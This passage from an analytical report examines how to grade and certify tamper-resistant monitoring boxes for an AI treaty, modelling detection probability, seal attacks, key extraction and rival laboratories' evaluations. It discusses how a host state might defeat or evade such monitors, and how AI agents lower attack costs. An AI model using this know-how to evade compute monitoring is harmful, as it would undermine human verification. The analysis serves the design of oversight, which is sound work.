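In September 2026, people working with AI agents twice broke the public record for factoring an RSA challenge number, which had stood at 829 bits since 2020. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (PostQuantum.com, 2026) reports that an engineer at the AI company Cognition reached 862 bits on 3 September and one at Anthropic reached 896 bits on 19 September. The agents adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics chips and then used idle machines. The records show that AI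 can take over programming work that once needed a specialist. However, both engineers had access to a great deal of computing power, so it is unclear what an ordinary attacker could do.

Breaking into the monitoring box takes both this kind of work and manual skill. An AI system can study drawings, write measurement software and analyse power readings, but someone still has to get a probe past the mesh. Suppose that, in the seven-week attack, AI cut the preparation from four weeks to one and let a proficient engineer replace the expert. In the general table, elapsed time would then score 4 points instead of 7, and expertise 3 instead of 6. An AI system that anyone can subscribe to would presumably count as standard equipment, which adds no points.

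| Attacker | Score before | Highest level met before | Score with AI | Highest level met with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider | 28 | AVA_VAN.5 | 22 | AVA_VAN.4 |
| Host state | 17 | AVA_VAN.3 | 11 | AVA_VAN.2 |

The assumptions are illustrative, but they show that a box could lose a level without any new physical method. Evaluators could use AI too, especially to read design documents and look for leaks in measurements. That would benefit new designs most. For boxes already in the host state's building, finding a flaw helps only if someone can correct it.

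The monitoring box's cryptography could also suddenly become insecure. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December 2026, reported that each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer American post-quantum standards. Both moved up their own switch to those standards to the first half of 2027.

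Outsiders can't tell from the statement whether ECDSA is affected. If it is, and the monitoring box uses ECDSA, a state that discovered the same weakness might eventually forge the box's signatures, and the box would keep its grade. A developer starting now could reduce this risk by choosing a post-quantum signature algorithm, although few validated devices offer one yet.

### What the schemes require after certification

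Certification schemes limit how long certificates last because grades can become outdated. Under the EU's scheme, a certificate is normally valid for no more than five years. For example, a certificate from BSI (2025) for a family of Infineon chips at AVA_VAN.5 is valid until August 2030. While the certificate is valid, EU rules require the holder to watch for new flaws and analyse any that might affect the product. If the threats have changed but the product has not, the holder can ask for a reassessment, in which the laboratory repeats the affected parts of the evaluation, chiefly the vulnerability analysis. BSI recommends regular reassessment, for instance every year, when others build on the certified product or need current results to manage their risks.

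A treaty would need to make such reassessments compulsory and set their dates. An annual review might still be too slow. Patel points out that when an urgent security patch comes out, users must either give up the certified version or keep a known flaw. Makers can report small changes in a maintenance update without repeating the whole evaluation. Janovsky and colleagues examined 25 such updates to products with new flaws. One left a vulnerable feature in place and told users to keep it switched off. Another came three years after certification and fixed three flaws that were public before the product was certified.

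After EUCLEAK, BSI issued three new certificates for Infineon TPMs with corrected software, according to heise online's *EUCLEAK*. A spokesperson said that analysis of other products was continuing and that some could be updated while others would need risk management. Roche expects that most installed chips cannot take the corrected library. If the monitoring box contained such a chip, inspectors would have to replace it or the whole box at every site.

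Inspectors would also need to hear about a flaw in time. Nemec and colleagues told Infineon about the flawed RSA keys on 1 February 2017. An Austrian health-service provider warned EU members in June, but the warning named other products, so Estonia could not tell that its identity cards were at risk. The Estonian government learned of the problem only at the beginning of September, shortly before local elections in which citizens could vote online with those cards. A treaty body could avoid this delay by keeping a full list of the chips and software libraries in the monitoring box and requiring their makers to report flaws to it directly. The host state should not receive the details before the inspectors have decided what to do with the boxes in service.

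## Why resistance to attack is not the chance of detection

When researchers publish a flaw like EUCLEAK, inspectors learn that a host state could have copied the signing key of any monitoring box with the affected chip, but not whether they would have noticed. A resistance grade measures how hard it is to copy the key. The chance of detection also depends on whether anyone would notice the attack and on how much an untouched box would reveal.

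### A model with three unknowns

The following model is only an illustration. The host state commits a violation and attacks the monitoring box to hide it. The inspecting side may notice the attack itself. Alternatively, the attack may fail unnoticed and leave a working box that reveals the violation. The detection probability *D*, as defined at the start, is then

*D* = *q* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *F*(*b*))*d*.

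| Term | Meaning | What it depends on for the monitoring box |
|---|---|---|
| *q* | Chance that the inspecting side notices the attack, during it or afterwards | Seals, cameras, timing of visits, skill of the inspectors |
| *F*(*b*) | Chance that an attacker with budget *b* defeats the box | Mesh, sensors and security chip, and the attacker's people, time and money |
| *d* | Chance that an intact box reveals the violation | What passes through the cables, and how well analysts can interpret the records |

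The formula assumes that the host state cheats whether or not its attack succeeds. It also assumes that a defeated box reveals nothing, that a box keeps working after a failed attack, and that inspectors are equally likely to notice successful and failed attacks. It counts noticing an attack as detecting the violation, but a torn seal proves only that somebody touched the box, and the state would probably blame a careless technician.

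Some of these assumptions can make the formula overestimate *D*. For example, a failed attack on the monitoring box would often erase its key and silence the box. If inspectors blamed the silence on a dead battery, they would have neither an alarm nor any records.

Two hypothetical boxes have the same mesh and the same chip. A state with budget *b* defeats either one nine times out of ten, so *F*(*b*) = 0.9. If the state leaves a box intact, the box reveals the violation with probability *d* = 0.9. The neglected box has plain seals and two announced visits a year, so its *q* is only 0.05. The watched box has uniquely patterned seals, a reliable camera and frequent surprise visits, which raise its *q* to 0.8.

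Neglected box: 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1 × 0.9 ≈ 0.14

Watched box: 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.9 ≈ 0.82

The inspecting side would catch about one violation in seven at the neglected box and four in five at the watched one. Under the rule *p* × *C* > *G*, the state's loss from exposure would have to be more than seven times its gain to deter a violation at the neglected box. At the watched box, a loss about 22 per cent above the gain would be enough.

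Changing *F*(*b*) while keeping *d* at 0.9 gives these values of *D*:

| *F*(*b*) | Neglected box (*q* = 0.05) | Watched box (*q* = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 0.14 | 0.82 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.89 |
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| 0 | 0.91 | 0.98 |

A box's resistance to attack affects the chance of detection a great deal if nobody is watching the box, but fairly little if somebody is. The detection probability is 0.82 both for a watched box that the state defeats nine times out of ten and for an unwatched box that it defeats one time in ten.

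The value of *d* is just as uncertain. Baker and colleagues list the analysis of network data as an open problem, separate from tamper-proofing. Researchers still have to find a way to confirm from the data passing between AI chips that the chips did only the declared work. The monitoring box captures even less of that data, because it records traffic where the cables leave the building, and forbidden training inside one building might hardly show there. If *d* were 0.2, a neglected box that the state could defeat only one time in ten would have a detection probability of 0.22.

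Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification, including chip features, network taps and whistleblower programmes. If the layers were fully independent and each had a 0.14 chance of detecting a violation, the chance that at least one would detect it would be 1 − 0.86^6 ≈ 0.60. The true figure could be much lower, since a state that controls the building and the staff might defeat several layers at once.

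A patient state might also wait to commit violations until it was sure its attack had worked. Every violation would then happen behind a defeated box, so *D* would equal *q*, which is 0.05 for the neglected box and 0.8 for the watched one. Greater resistance would make such violations rarer but would not make inspectors more likely to catch those that happened.

### How few points detection carries

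Common Criteria evaluators can account for the risk of detection in only one factor, the window of opportunity. In the general table, this factor contributes at most 10 of the 25 points that AVA_VAN.5 requires. In the sealed-box table, it contributes at most 4 points for identification and 5 for exploitation, out of the 35 required. The smartcard table does not include this factor.

Most of these points depend on how long the attacker has access, not on who is watching. According to the Joint Interpretation Library, the sealed-box table includes this factor because long access "may increase the likelihood of detection". But evaluators rate half an hour's access as easy and a week's as difficult, whether or not the room is guarded. Only the "unlimited" rating, which is for access with no risk of detection, depends directly on whether anyone is watching.

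The neglected and watched boxes could get the same grade, even though their detection probabilities are 0.14 and 0.82. In the sealed-box table, the host state's version of the seven-week attack scored 19 points, with none for the window of opportunity. For the watched box, an evaluator could reasonably add points for exploitation but not for identification, because the state works out its method on its own practice boxes. That adds at most 5 points, for a total of 24, and scores of 19 and 24 both mean AVA_VAN.3.

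A grade does not determine *F*(*b*) either. Taken literally, a Common Criteria score makes *F* a step function, where attackers with less than the required potential always fail and those with more always succeed. A well-funded state has more than the required potential for any device with a known attack. If the laboratory found no attack, nobody knows where the step is. A FIPS 140 level does not take an attacker's budget into account. Neither scheme determines *d*, because neither tests whether the records would reveal a forbidden training run.

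### Effort to breach as a random variable

*Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security* (Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues, 1993) proposed replacing the step with a curve. The paper discussed the levels in the US government's "Orange Book", a forerunner of Common Criteria. These levels mostly reflected how many safeguards the developers had put in, and nobody could know whether a system at a higher level was more secure in use.

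Their model was reliability engineering. An engineer can describe a pump by the probability that it will run for a given number of hours without failing. Hours do not suit security, because a system that nobody attacks can run for ever without a breach. Littlewood and colleagues therefore measure the attacker's *effort*, which combines money, time, skill and anything else the attacker spends. If *E* is the effort needed for the next breach, then

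*R*(*e*) = P(*E* > *e*) and *F*(*e*) = 1 − *R*(*e*).

*R*(*e*) is the chance that the system survives an effort of *e*, and *F*(*e*) is the chance that it doesn't. *F*(*b*) in the detection model is the same function evaluated at the attacker's full budget, *b*.

The simplest curve assumes that each extra unit of effort is as likely to succeed as the last. The earlier estimate used this assumption to give ten specialists an 86 per cent chance of finding a weakness within a year. Littlewood and colleagues give reasons to doubt it. Attackers try their best ideas first, so their chances should fall as the effort continues, but they also learn from their failures, which should raise their chances. These effects might cancel out, but only data could show whether they do.

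The curve may also never reach 1, because some systems might withstand unlimited effort. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that the monitoring box has no weakness of the kind the specialists are looking for. Their chance of success within a year then falls from 86 to about 61 per cent, and no budget can raise it above 70 per cent.

Littlewood and colleagues treat these probabilities as judgements that depend on what a person knows. The owner knows the system but not the attacks to come, while the attacker knows the planned attacks but not how the system will respond, so their curves will usually differ. The owner may also miss some breaches. They count the consequences of detection as a loss to the attacker, separate from the effort of breaking in, so even a perfect measurement of *F* would not give *q*.

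Littlewood and colleagues suggested collecting data by having "tame" attackers attack a test system while researchers recorded their actions and interviewed them. *Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting* (Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues, 1993) described a pilot experiment. *Towards operational measures of computer security* (Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues, 1995) reported two experiments on how to measure attackers' effort and rewards.

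Littlewood and colleagues advised starting with systems of modest security, because only those would suffer enough breaches to study. Verification hardware is meant to be highly secure, so it should suffer very few. Suppose a treaty body wants 95 per cent confidence that a team with 120 person-months, such as ten specialists working for a year, has at most a one in ten chance of defeating the monitoring box. Even if every test team failed, the body would need 29 teams, because 0.9^29 is just under 0.05. That is 290 person-years of work, and the teams would have to be as capable as the state's and not share ideas.

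### Filing cabinets rated by the traces of entry

The US government's rating for steel filing cabinets that hold classified papers separates how long entry takes from how visible it is. The definitions and test rules below come from the General Services Administration's *Filing Cabinet, Legal and Letter Size, Uninsulated, Security* (2000). The agency has since revised the specification, but its current guide, *GSA-Approved Security Container and Vault Door Program* (2026), gives the same times.

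| Type of entry | Who could notice it afterwards | Class 5 cabinet resists for | Class 6 cabinet resists for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surreptitious | Nobody, not even a qualified inspector | 20 man-hours | 20 man-hours |
| Covert | A qualified inspector, but not an ordinary user | 30 man-minutes | 30 man-minutes |
| Forced | Any user | 10 man-minutes | No requirement |

Government-approved testers obtain these figures by trying to break in. They study the design beforehand and may try as many methods as they like, with no more than two people working at once. Timing starts when they pick up their tools and pauses only for rest and safety precautions. The cabinet fails if they get in before the time is up. The 20 man-hours are therefore a pass mark, not an average. Two testers working together would reach it after ten hours.

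The permitted tools also differ, so the three times are not directly comparable. For surreptitious entry, testers may use any tools weighing up to 150 pounds (68 kilograms) in total. For covert entry they may use ordinary drills but no explosives or cutting torches, and for forced entry they may use only unpowered tools. The times exclude preparation, whereas a Common Criteria score includes the work of devising the attack.

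Class 6 cabinets are approved for Top Secret papers even though they are not required to resist forced entry, presumably because their owners expect to notice a forced drawer. A Common Criteria total cannot reflect this trade-off between resistance and detection because it does not record whether the easiest attack destroys the device or leaves no visible damage.

The ratings do not include a probability of detection. Covert entry is defined as entry that a qualified inspector could detect, but the specification does not require anyone to measure how often inspectors do. The times are also meant for buildings with guards and staff. A host state with almost six months between inspections could easily spend 20 man-hours on a box.

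### Timed attacks on seals

Of the monitoring box's parts, seals contribute most directly to *q*. Johnston (2006), in *Tamper-Indicating Seals*, distinguishes them from locks, which delay an intruder, and from alarms, which signal an intrusion immediately. A seal only records that somebody entered, and it may be easy to break as long as it is hard to repair.

Johnston led a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory that tested seals for many years. The team defined *defeating* a seal as opening it, then closing it again or replacing it with a counterfeit, without being detected. An attack on a seal therefore succeeds only if it escapes detection, whereas a Common Criteria attack on a key can succeed even if it is detected.

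Los Alamos National Laboratory (1997) announced 132 successful entries on 94 different seals, which took between three seconds and two hours, with an average of four minutes. Most of the seals were in widespread use, some for critical purposes (Johnston and Garcia, *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices*). By 2006, Johnston's team had studied 244 seals in detail, and the fastest attack on each took 1.4 minutes on average, with a median of 43 seconds (Johnston, Warner and colleagues, 2006, *New Tamper-Indicating Seals*).

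These times are for one well-practised person working alone with simple tools. They leave out the practice, which often took much longer than devising the attack. The team took a median of 12 minutes to devise an attack that eventually worked.

Price was a poor guide to quality. The most expensive seals cost 10,000 times as much as the cheapest, but each extra dollar added an average of only 0.3 seconds to the time needed to defeat a seal. Simple methods also defeated seals for nuclear applications. Johnston and colleagues found simple, inexpensive countermeasures for 60 per cent of the attacks, often just a change in how people installed or inspected the seal.

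A defeat time does not give *q*, because whether a defeat succeeds depends on the inspector. In Johnston and Garcia, *Analyzing Vulnerability Results for Tags and Tamper-Indicating Seals*, the two researchers write that inspectors will sometimes miss a crude attack and sometimes catch a subtle one. They therefore sort defeats by the most thorough inspection that the attack would survive:

| Type of defeat | Inspection that it survives |
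|---|---|
| 1 | The usual procedure |
| 2 | An unusually careful look at the outside |
| 3 | Opening the seal and examining the inside too |
| 4 | The best available forensic methods |

They classed about 15 per cent of 289 defeats as type 4 because they knew of no technology that could reveal them. A better inspection would have raised *q* for the other 85 per cent without any change to the seal.

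Tests of inspectors are much rarer than tests of seals. Johnston and Garcia report that sponsors seldom pay for rigorous blind trials, in which inspectors do not know which seals the testers have attacked. Managers also tend to send their best inspectors to these trials, and they arrive on high alert. In one brief test, 72 experts at a conference tried to identify food and drug packages that an undergraduate had tampered with. Johnston reports that they did no better than random guessing. Consumer packaging is an easy target, so the result is weak evidence about a patterned seal that inspectors can compare with a photograph, but it is a good reason to measure *q* instead of assuming it.

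Such a measurement must also count false alarms, which the detection model leaves out. An inspector who declared every box tampered with would have a *q* of 1 but be useless. If inspectors wrongly suspected 2 per cent of untouched boxes, a full round of checks on 500 boxes would produce about ten false accusations, and the host state would soon have grounds to dismiss a true one.

Measuring *q* for known methods would be far cheaper than measuring *F*(*b*). Suppose a red team opened and reclosed 14 boxes and mixed them with untouched ones. If the inspectors identified all 14, the treaty body could be 95 per cent confident that *q* was at least 0.8 for those methods, but it would learn nothing about methods the red team had not thought of.

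Johnston and colleagues see a basic weakness in ordinary seals, which must store the evidence of tampering until an inspector arrives, giving an intruder time to hide or erase it. Their prototypes instead store a secret that shows nobody has opened the container, and erase it at the first sign of entry. One prototype, the Time Trap, uses about $8 of parts and displays a two-letter code that depends on the time of opening. An intruder who tries to fake the code gets one guess among 169 possibilities, a 0.6 per cent chance of being right.

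The monitoring box's signing key works the same way, since a box without its key cannot show that it is intact. The 0.6 per cent figure is exact because the designers know how many codes there are, but it applies only if the sensor detects the entry. As with the random hash challenges, nobody can calculate the chance that an attacker gets past the physical protection.

### Delay and detection at guarded sites

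Engineers who protect nuclear sites from intruders estimate delay and detection separately and then combine them. In a method that Sandia National Laboratories developed in the 1970s, analysts trace an intruder's path through the site. For each barrier, they estimate the chance that a sensor detects the intruder and the time the intruder needs to get through. Both estimates can come from trials in which people climb fences, cut through doors and try to evade sensors. The analysts then compare the time the intruder still needs after detection with the time guards take to arrive.

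In this invented example, the guards need eight minutes.

| Place of detection | Chance of detection | Time the intruder still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Fence | 0.5 | 12 minutes |
| Door | 0.8 | 10 minutes |
| Vault | 0.9 | 4 minutes |

Only alarms at the fence and the door give the guards enough time, so the chance of stopping the intruder is 1 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.9. The vault has the best sensor, but an alarm there comes too late. If a thicker wall raised the last figure to nine minutes, the vault alarm would count as well and the chance would rise to 0.99. But without working sensors, the guards would not come, even if the wall were much thicker.

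Treaty inspectors do not have to catch the host state in the act, because evidence found later may be enough. But the mesh's three weeks of delay help them only if someone might visit during those weeks, so the delay adds nothing to *q* if the state knows the dates of all visits.

### Detection goals in nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, bases its detection goals on the violation instead of the device. For separated plutonium, its goal is to detect the loss of 8 kilograms within one month. Eight kilograms is roughly what a state might need for a first bomb, including losses in manufacture, and the one-month limit reflects how quickly a state could turn the material into weapon parts.

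In the 1970s the agency's advisers proposed a detection probability of 90 to 95 per cent, with a false-alarm rate of no more than 5 per cent. These figures were targets rather than measurements, and inspectors can choose a sample large enough to meet them. Suppose a store holds 200 cans with 1 kilogram of plutonium each. A state that wants 8 kilograms has to empty eight cans. If inspectors measure 50 cans at random, the chance that they miss all eight is about 0.75^8, or 10 per cent, so the chance of detection is about 90 per cent.

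A goal of this kind specifies the size of the violation, the time allowed for detection and the tolerable rate of false alarms, all of which a grade leaves open. An AI treaty could set a similar goal, such as a 90 per cent chance of detecting, within three months, a month of forbidden training on ten thousand chips.

The goal does not make the seals stronger, though. IAEA inspectors use seals partly to avoid measuring the same material again at every visit. If a state could open and reclose a seal unnoticed, it could remove the material between measurements, and the 90 per cent figure would no longer hold. Nuclear inspectors who doubt a seal can still weigh and measure the material behind it. If a monitoring box's key is stolen, inspectors may have only false records to check, unless cameras, power meters or people provide other evidence.

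### Could resistance make detection unnecessary?

One objection is that a strong enough box would deter attacks, so inspectors would not need to be able to notice them. A state that expected its attack to fail would have to obey the treaty or cheat while the box was working. The model partly supports this argument. As *F*(*b*) approaches 0, even the neglected box reaches a detection probability of 0.91 if *d* is high.

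But whether a state tries depends on what an attempt costs and what it might gain. Let *K* be the cost of the attack, and suppose that the state cheats only if the attack succeeds unnoticed. If inspectors notice the attack, the state pays the cost of exposure, *C*, and loses the gain, *G*. An attempt is worthwhile on average when

(1 − *q*)*F*(*b*)*G* − *qC* − *K* > 0.

Suppose a violation is worth $2 billion to a state and exposure would cost it $3 billion. Both figures are invented. The attack costs $10 million, the most that RAND allows for a standard state operation, and the box is strong enough that it succeeds only one time in a hundred. If nobody can notice the attempt, the state pays $10 million for an expected gain of $20 million, so it should try. If the attempt has a 1 per cent chance of being noticed, the state should instead expect to lose about $20 million overall.

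Resistance does greatly reduce how much detection the treaty needs. If the attack succeeded nine times out of ten, *q* would have to exceed 37 per cent to make the attempt unprofitable, compared with about a third of 1 per cent for the very strong box. But a low chance of success may not deter anyone when the gain is large and failure carries no penalty. Johnston makes a similar point about locks, which work partly because of the threat of capture and punishment.

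While the state's engineers are practising on replicas, failure has no consequence beyond the cost of the work. By the time they approach a sealed box, their chance of success has risen above one in a hundred. The state also acts on its own estimate of *F*(*b*), which may be much better informed than the treaty body's.

The objection also requires evidence that *F*(*b*) is that low for a state, and no existing grade provides it. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a team with a given budget succeeds at most one time in a hundred, a treaty body would need 299 independent teams to try and all of them to fail.

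## Who would grade an untested device, and what the grade could be used for

No treaty body is likely to pay for 299 test teams, or even for the 29 that a looser limit would require. It would more probably order an ordinary evaluation and then have to decide how far to rely on the result. For the monitoring box, that decision depends on what the laboratory has to work with and whose laboratory it is.

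### What a first certificate could rest on

Evaluators of a new payment terminal can study years of attacks on older terminals. They also have a *protection profile*, an agreed list of threats and security requirements for one type of product. The European Commission's December 2025 list of recommended profiles includes none for equipment that monitors AI.

A developer can do without a profile, since ENISA's *EUCC* page confirms that an applicant may write its own security target from scratch. The monitoring box could even aim for AVA_VAN.5 this way, because scoring rules for sealed boxes already exist. Above AVA_VAN.3, hardware that fits none of Europe's listed types or profiles needs an exception. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024), the certification body must justify the exception, propose an evaluation method and wait for a national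 authority to approve it.

But a developer who writes the security target also chooses the threats, and rival states would want to agree on those first, which could take years. According to the Common Criteria Portal's *News and Events* page, an international group that wrote a profile for "dedicated security components", such as chips that store keys, released its first draft document in December 2016 and version 1.0 of the profile in September 2020. A group for printers and copiers, which were already familiar products, needed only 13 months from its first public draft to version 1.0.

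The evaluation then usually takes a further period of months to years and costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to Patel. Harack and colleagues expect that five years of serious effort could make rules for data-centre computing verifiable, and a profile and an evaluation done one after the other could use up most of that time. Starting the profile while engineers are still building prototypes would save time.

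Somebody also has to compile a catalogue of attacks. *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform* (O'Donoghue, 2026) describes how GlobalPlatform, an industry body for secure chips and software, does this. Developers, laboratories and certification bodies each send at most two specialists, who sign a non-disclosure agreement and draw up a list of attacks, a way of rating them and guidance for evaluators. The group exists partly because evaluators had been using the smartcard table on products it was never meant for.

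In O'Donoghue's example, a published attack on the protected part of a phone's processor chained four software flaws. Rated separately, each flaw scores only 6 to 8 points for identification, although the attacker needed all four. O'Donoghue says the smartcard method doesn't really deal with multi-part attacks, and that neither table has a settled way to count the time that AI agents save. A catalogue for verification hardware would need a way to handle both.

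The first certificate for the monitoring box would therefore rest on the developer's documents, one laboratory's own ideas and tests, and the certificates of bought-in parts. European rules require the laboratory that evaluated a certified chip to share relevant information with the one that evaluates the whole product. The mesh and the recorder would have no earlier evaluation to draw on, and under Breier and Hou's rule they would get no credit for untested resistance.

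### Which certificates cross borders

The Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA), the main agreement on accepting foreign certificates, had 36 participants by August 2025. The Common Criteria Portal's *Members of the CCRA*, which predates the five latest arrivals, lists 18 that issue certificates, including the United States, Germany, India and Singapore. The others only recognise them. The United Kingdom switched to only recognising certificates in 2019 because demand was low and it saw product evaluation as less and less relevant to its wider security.

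Applus+ Laboratories' *Shanghai IT laboratory receives ISO/IEC 17025 accreditation* explains that mutual recognition stops at EAL2, which includes only AVA_VAN.2. It can go up to EAL4 for profiles the participants developed together. European states accept one another's highest levels, but only for specific technologies such as smartcards and security boxes. An American agency therefore has no obligation to accept a German AVA_VAN.5 verdict on the monitoring box, even though the two countries are allies.

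China and Russia are not among the participants, but China uses the same criteria. The China National Standardization Administration's *GB/T 18336.1-2024* (2024) is the first part of a national standard that took effect in November 2024. Code of China, which sells translations, lists the second part as identical to the 2022 international text. Applus+ has a laboratory in Shanghai accredited for Common Criteria work. Chinese and European evaluators could therefore work from much the same text, but their governments have not agreed to accept each other's conclusions.

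A treaty might use the EU's scheme, which allows recognition agreements with outside countries. For levels from AVA_VAN.3 upwards, the other country must have an independent public authority and join a system of mutual checks on certification bodies. These conditions depend on a good deal of trust. ENISA reports that even the EU scheme and the worldwide arrangement have only a short-term solution so far, under which some European certificates also carry the worldwide mark.

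The United States and Europe also use Common Criteria differently. The American scheme has dropped EALs and requires *exact conformance*, meaning every product in a category must meet the same profile, "no more and no less", as Patel writes. Its vulnerability analysis is usually shallow. Sec-certs, the public database behind Janovsky and colleagues' study, lists an email program that the American scheme certified in 2019 at AVA_VAN.1. It also lists a Norwegian certificate at AVA_VAN.4 for a Thales device that passes data between networks with different security levels.

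The American approach makes products easier to compare, while the European one makes evaluators search harder for weaknesses. AVA_VAN.1 would mean almost nothing for a device as new as the monitoring box, but an evaluation at a high level could leave out the host state if the developer alone wrote the security target. A treaty could combine the two approaches by fixing the requirements in a shared profile and demanding a deep search for weaknesses. The ND iTC's *ND Supporting Document 4.0* (2025) is a partial model. It accompanies the profile for network devices and prescribes the sources, process and reporting for the evaluators' vulnerability analysis.

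### A laboratory that both sides would accept

A laboratory in a third state, such as Singapore or India, could grade the device, but it would hold a lot of sensitive material. The EU's rules require an applicant to give the laboratory everything it needs, including source code where necessary. Intelligence services on both sides would have good reason to recruit the laboratory's staff, and each side would suspect the other of having succeeded.

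Another possibility is *duplicate evaluation*, in which each side's laboratory examines the same design separately. This protects a state against a careless or dishonest foreign laboratory, but the host state's laboratory could keep the flaws it finds secret. Suppose each laboratory spends 60 person-months searching for the invented flaw described earlier, which takes 60 person-months to find on average. Each has a 63 per cent chance of finding it, and the chance that at least one does is 86 per cent. If the host state's laboratory keeps its findings secret, the inspecting side has only its own 63 per cent chance, and in nearly one case in four the host state would know of the flaw and the inspecting side would not.

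A reciprocal treaty gives both laboratories some reason to be honest. Both countries would use the same devices, so a state that hid a flaw to cheat would also be relying on flawed devices to watch its rival. It might still stay silent if it valued its own freedom to cheat more than its ability to catch the rival cheating, or if it thought the rival's engineers were less likely to find the flaw.

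In a *joint evaluation*, specialists from both sides work together and see every result, so neither side can conceal what the team finds. Specialists can still keep their best ideas to themselves. The drawback is that the host state learns how to attack the box. If its engineers leave the laboratory with tested instructions for the seven-week attack, that attack drops from 19 points in the sealed-box table to 11 for them, which is too few for the box to earn any rating.

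Practice on open samples would teach the engineers still more. The laboratory can count and destroy the samples, but it can't make the engineers forget what they learned. The EU scheme restricts this kind of knowledge even among friendly governments. When a certification body tells a national authority about a flaw in a certified product, it must leave out how to exploit the flaw.

The loss is smaller if the design is open, because the host state can already build its own practice boxes. It is also temporary if the developer corrects each weakness before any box goes into service. Joint evaluation therefore suits a design that can still change, but would be a poor way to examine boxes already in the host state's racks that nobody can update.

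Rivals could also begin by checking each other's competence on a harmless device. The EU scheme requires a *peer assessment* at least every five years for bodies that issue certificates at AVA_VAN.3 or higher. Experts from at least two other member states examine past evaluations, and for smartcards and security boxes they also visit the laboratory and question its evaluators about attack methods. Two rival laboratories could assess each other in the same way, using an old payment terminal. Each side would learn whether the other's evaluators were skilled, but not whether they would be honest about the monitoring box.

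### Instruments for nuclear disarmament

The closest precedent comes from nuclear disarmament. An inspector can confirm that a sealed container holds plutonium from a warhead by measuring its radiation, but the full measurement would reveal secrets about the weapon. Engineers therefore put the detector behind an *information barrier*, which hides the data and shows only a red or green light. The host state must be sure that the instrument leaks nothing, and the inspector must be sure that nobody has rigged the green light. Specialists call the inspector's task *authentication*.

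The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on such instruments from 1996 to 2002 under the Trilateral Initiative. In August 2000, American scientists at Los Alamos showed Russian visitors a system that measured a real weapon component behind a barrier. Russia's nuclear laboratory at Sarov later built an instrument with American laboratories and demonstrated it to a joint audience in June 2009, using several kilograms of plutonium. The instrument had an open mode that displayed all the data for unclassified material, so visitors could check that it worked, and a secure mode that showed only the lights.

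From 2007, the United Kingdom and Norway studied the same problem together and designed an information barrier. A host would never let inspectors take away an instrument that had measured a real warhead. Inspectors could instead choose at random from several identical units, using one and taking others home to dismantle. If the host supplied ten units and doctored one, and the inspectors dismantled five and used one of the rest, the host would have a 10 per cent chance of getting the doctored unit into use undetected. Doctoring more units would lower its chances, assuming that dismantling a unit reveals the change.

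The physicists Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser tried to make dismantling more informative by building a prototype around the 6502, a processor from the 1970s. The chip has only a few thousand transistors, and its makers are very unlikely to have planned a back door for warhead inspections.

These projects showed that laboratories from rival states can build and demonstrate sensitive equipment together. They did not resolve how an inspector can trust a unit that the host has had sole access to, and no disarmament treaty has yet used the instruments to verify warhead dismantlement. The instruments' designers tried to build confidence through simple parts, joint construction and random selection rather than a resistance grade.

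The monitoring box could use all three methods, but it would be harder to protect than a radiation instrument. A radiation measurement can be finished within hours while both sides watch, and the instrument can then be stored under both sides' seals. The box is alone with the host state for almost six months at a time, and random selection before installation does not protect it during that period.

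### Four uses for a grade

*Rejecting weak designs* requires the least trust. If one side's laboratory finds an easy attack, the other side can repeat it on a new device. It doesn't matter whether the finder was hostile or whether the points have a unit. A failure to find attacks can't be checked this way, so a pass from a rival's laboratory is worth much less than a fail. The treaty would have to fix the rejection threshold beforehand and require that the other side be able to reproduce the attack. Otherwise, a state that disliked verification could object to every design.

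*Ranking designs* is reasonable if the same table, version and assumed attacker apply to all of them, and if the laboratories search equally hard. Suppose two designs each contain a 60-month flaw like the one above. A laboratory that spends 3 person-months on one has a 5 per cent chance of finding its flaw, and one that spends 30 on the other has a 39 per cent chance. The second design is more likely to get the lower score, only because its laboratory searched longer. Both laboratories should therefore examine both designs for the same number of hours. If they disagree about the order, or if changing one factor by one level would reverse it, the treaty body should treat the designs as tied and choose on other grounds, such as the quality of the seals.

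*A minimum in a treaty annex* needs much more precise wording than "AVA_VAN.5". The annex has to name both the scoring table and the edition of the criteria. ISO/IEC (2026) published a fifth edition in May, while the EU scheme is based on the 2022 edition and lets certification bodies use older ones until the end of 2027. The 2022 edition is probably the best common basis, since China's standard also draws on it. The annex should also spell out the host state's advantages, set a minimum number of hours for the search, and allow a technical body to update these details without reopening the treaty. Developers will design for whatever the annex measures, so the annex also needs separate requirements for seals and inspections.

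*Evidence for people who estimate a probability* is the most ambitious use. A grade helps them with only one term of the detection model, the chance that the host state defeats the box, and even there they may learn more from the length of the search than from the grade. Suppose they are at first 70 per cent sure that the box contains a flaw of the 60-month kind, and a laboratory then searches and finds nothing. The table applies Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability in light of new evidence. The last column gives the chance that the host state's ten specialists would find such a flaw within a year.

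| Unsuccessful search, in person-months | Chance that the box has the flaw | Chance that the host state finds it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 61% |
| 3 | 69% | 60% |
| 60 | 46% | 40% |
| 120 | 24% | 21% |

The box could receive the same AVA_VAN.5 certificate in each of the last three rows. An ordinary three-month test hardly changes the estimate, but ten years of work reduces the host state's chances by about two thirds. At an assumed $25,000 a month for a specialist, that work would cost $3 million, less than a third of the most that RAND allows for an ordinary state operation.

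The percentages depend on an invented starting belief and an invented search rate, and real estimators would disagree about both. The estimators should work separately from the evaluators, write down their estimates before they see the results, and give ranges. They also need separate evidence for the other two terms of the model.

### What the report on the monitoring box should contain

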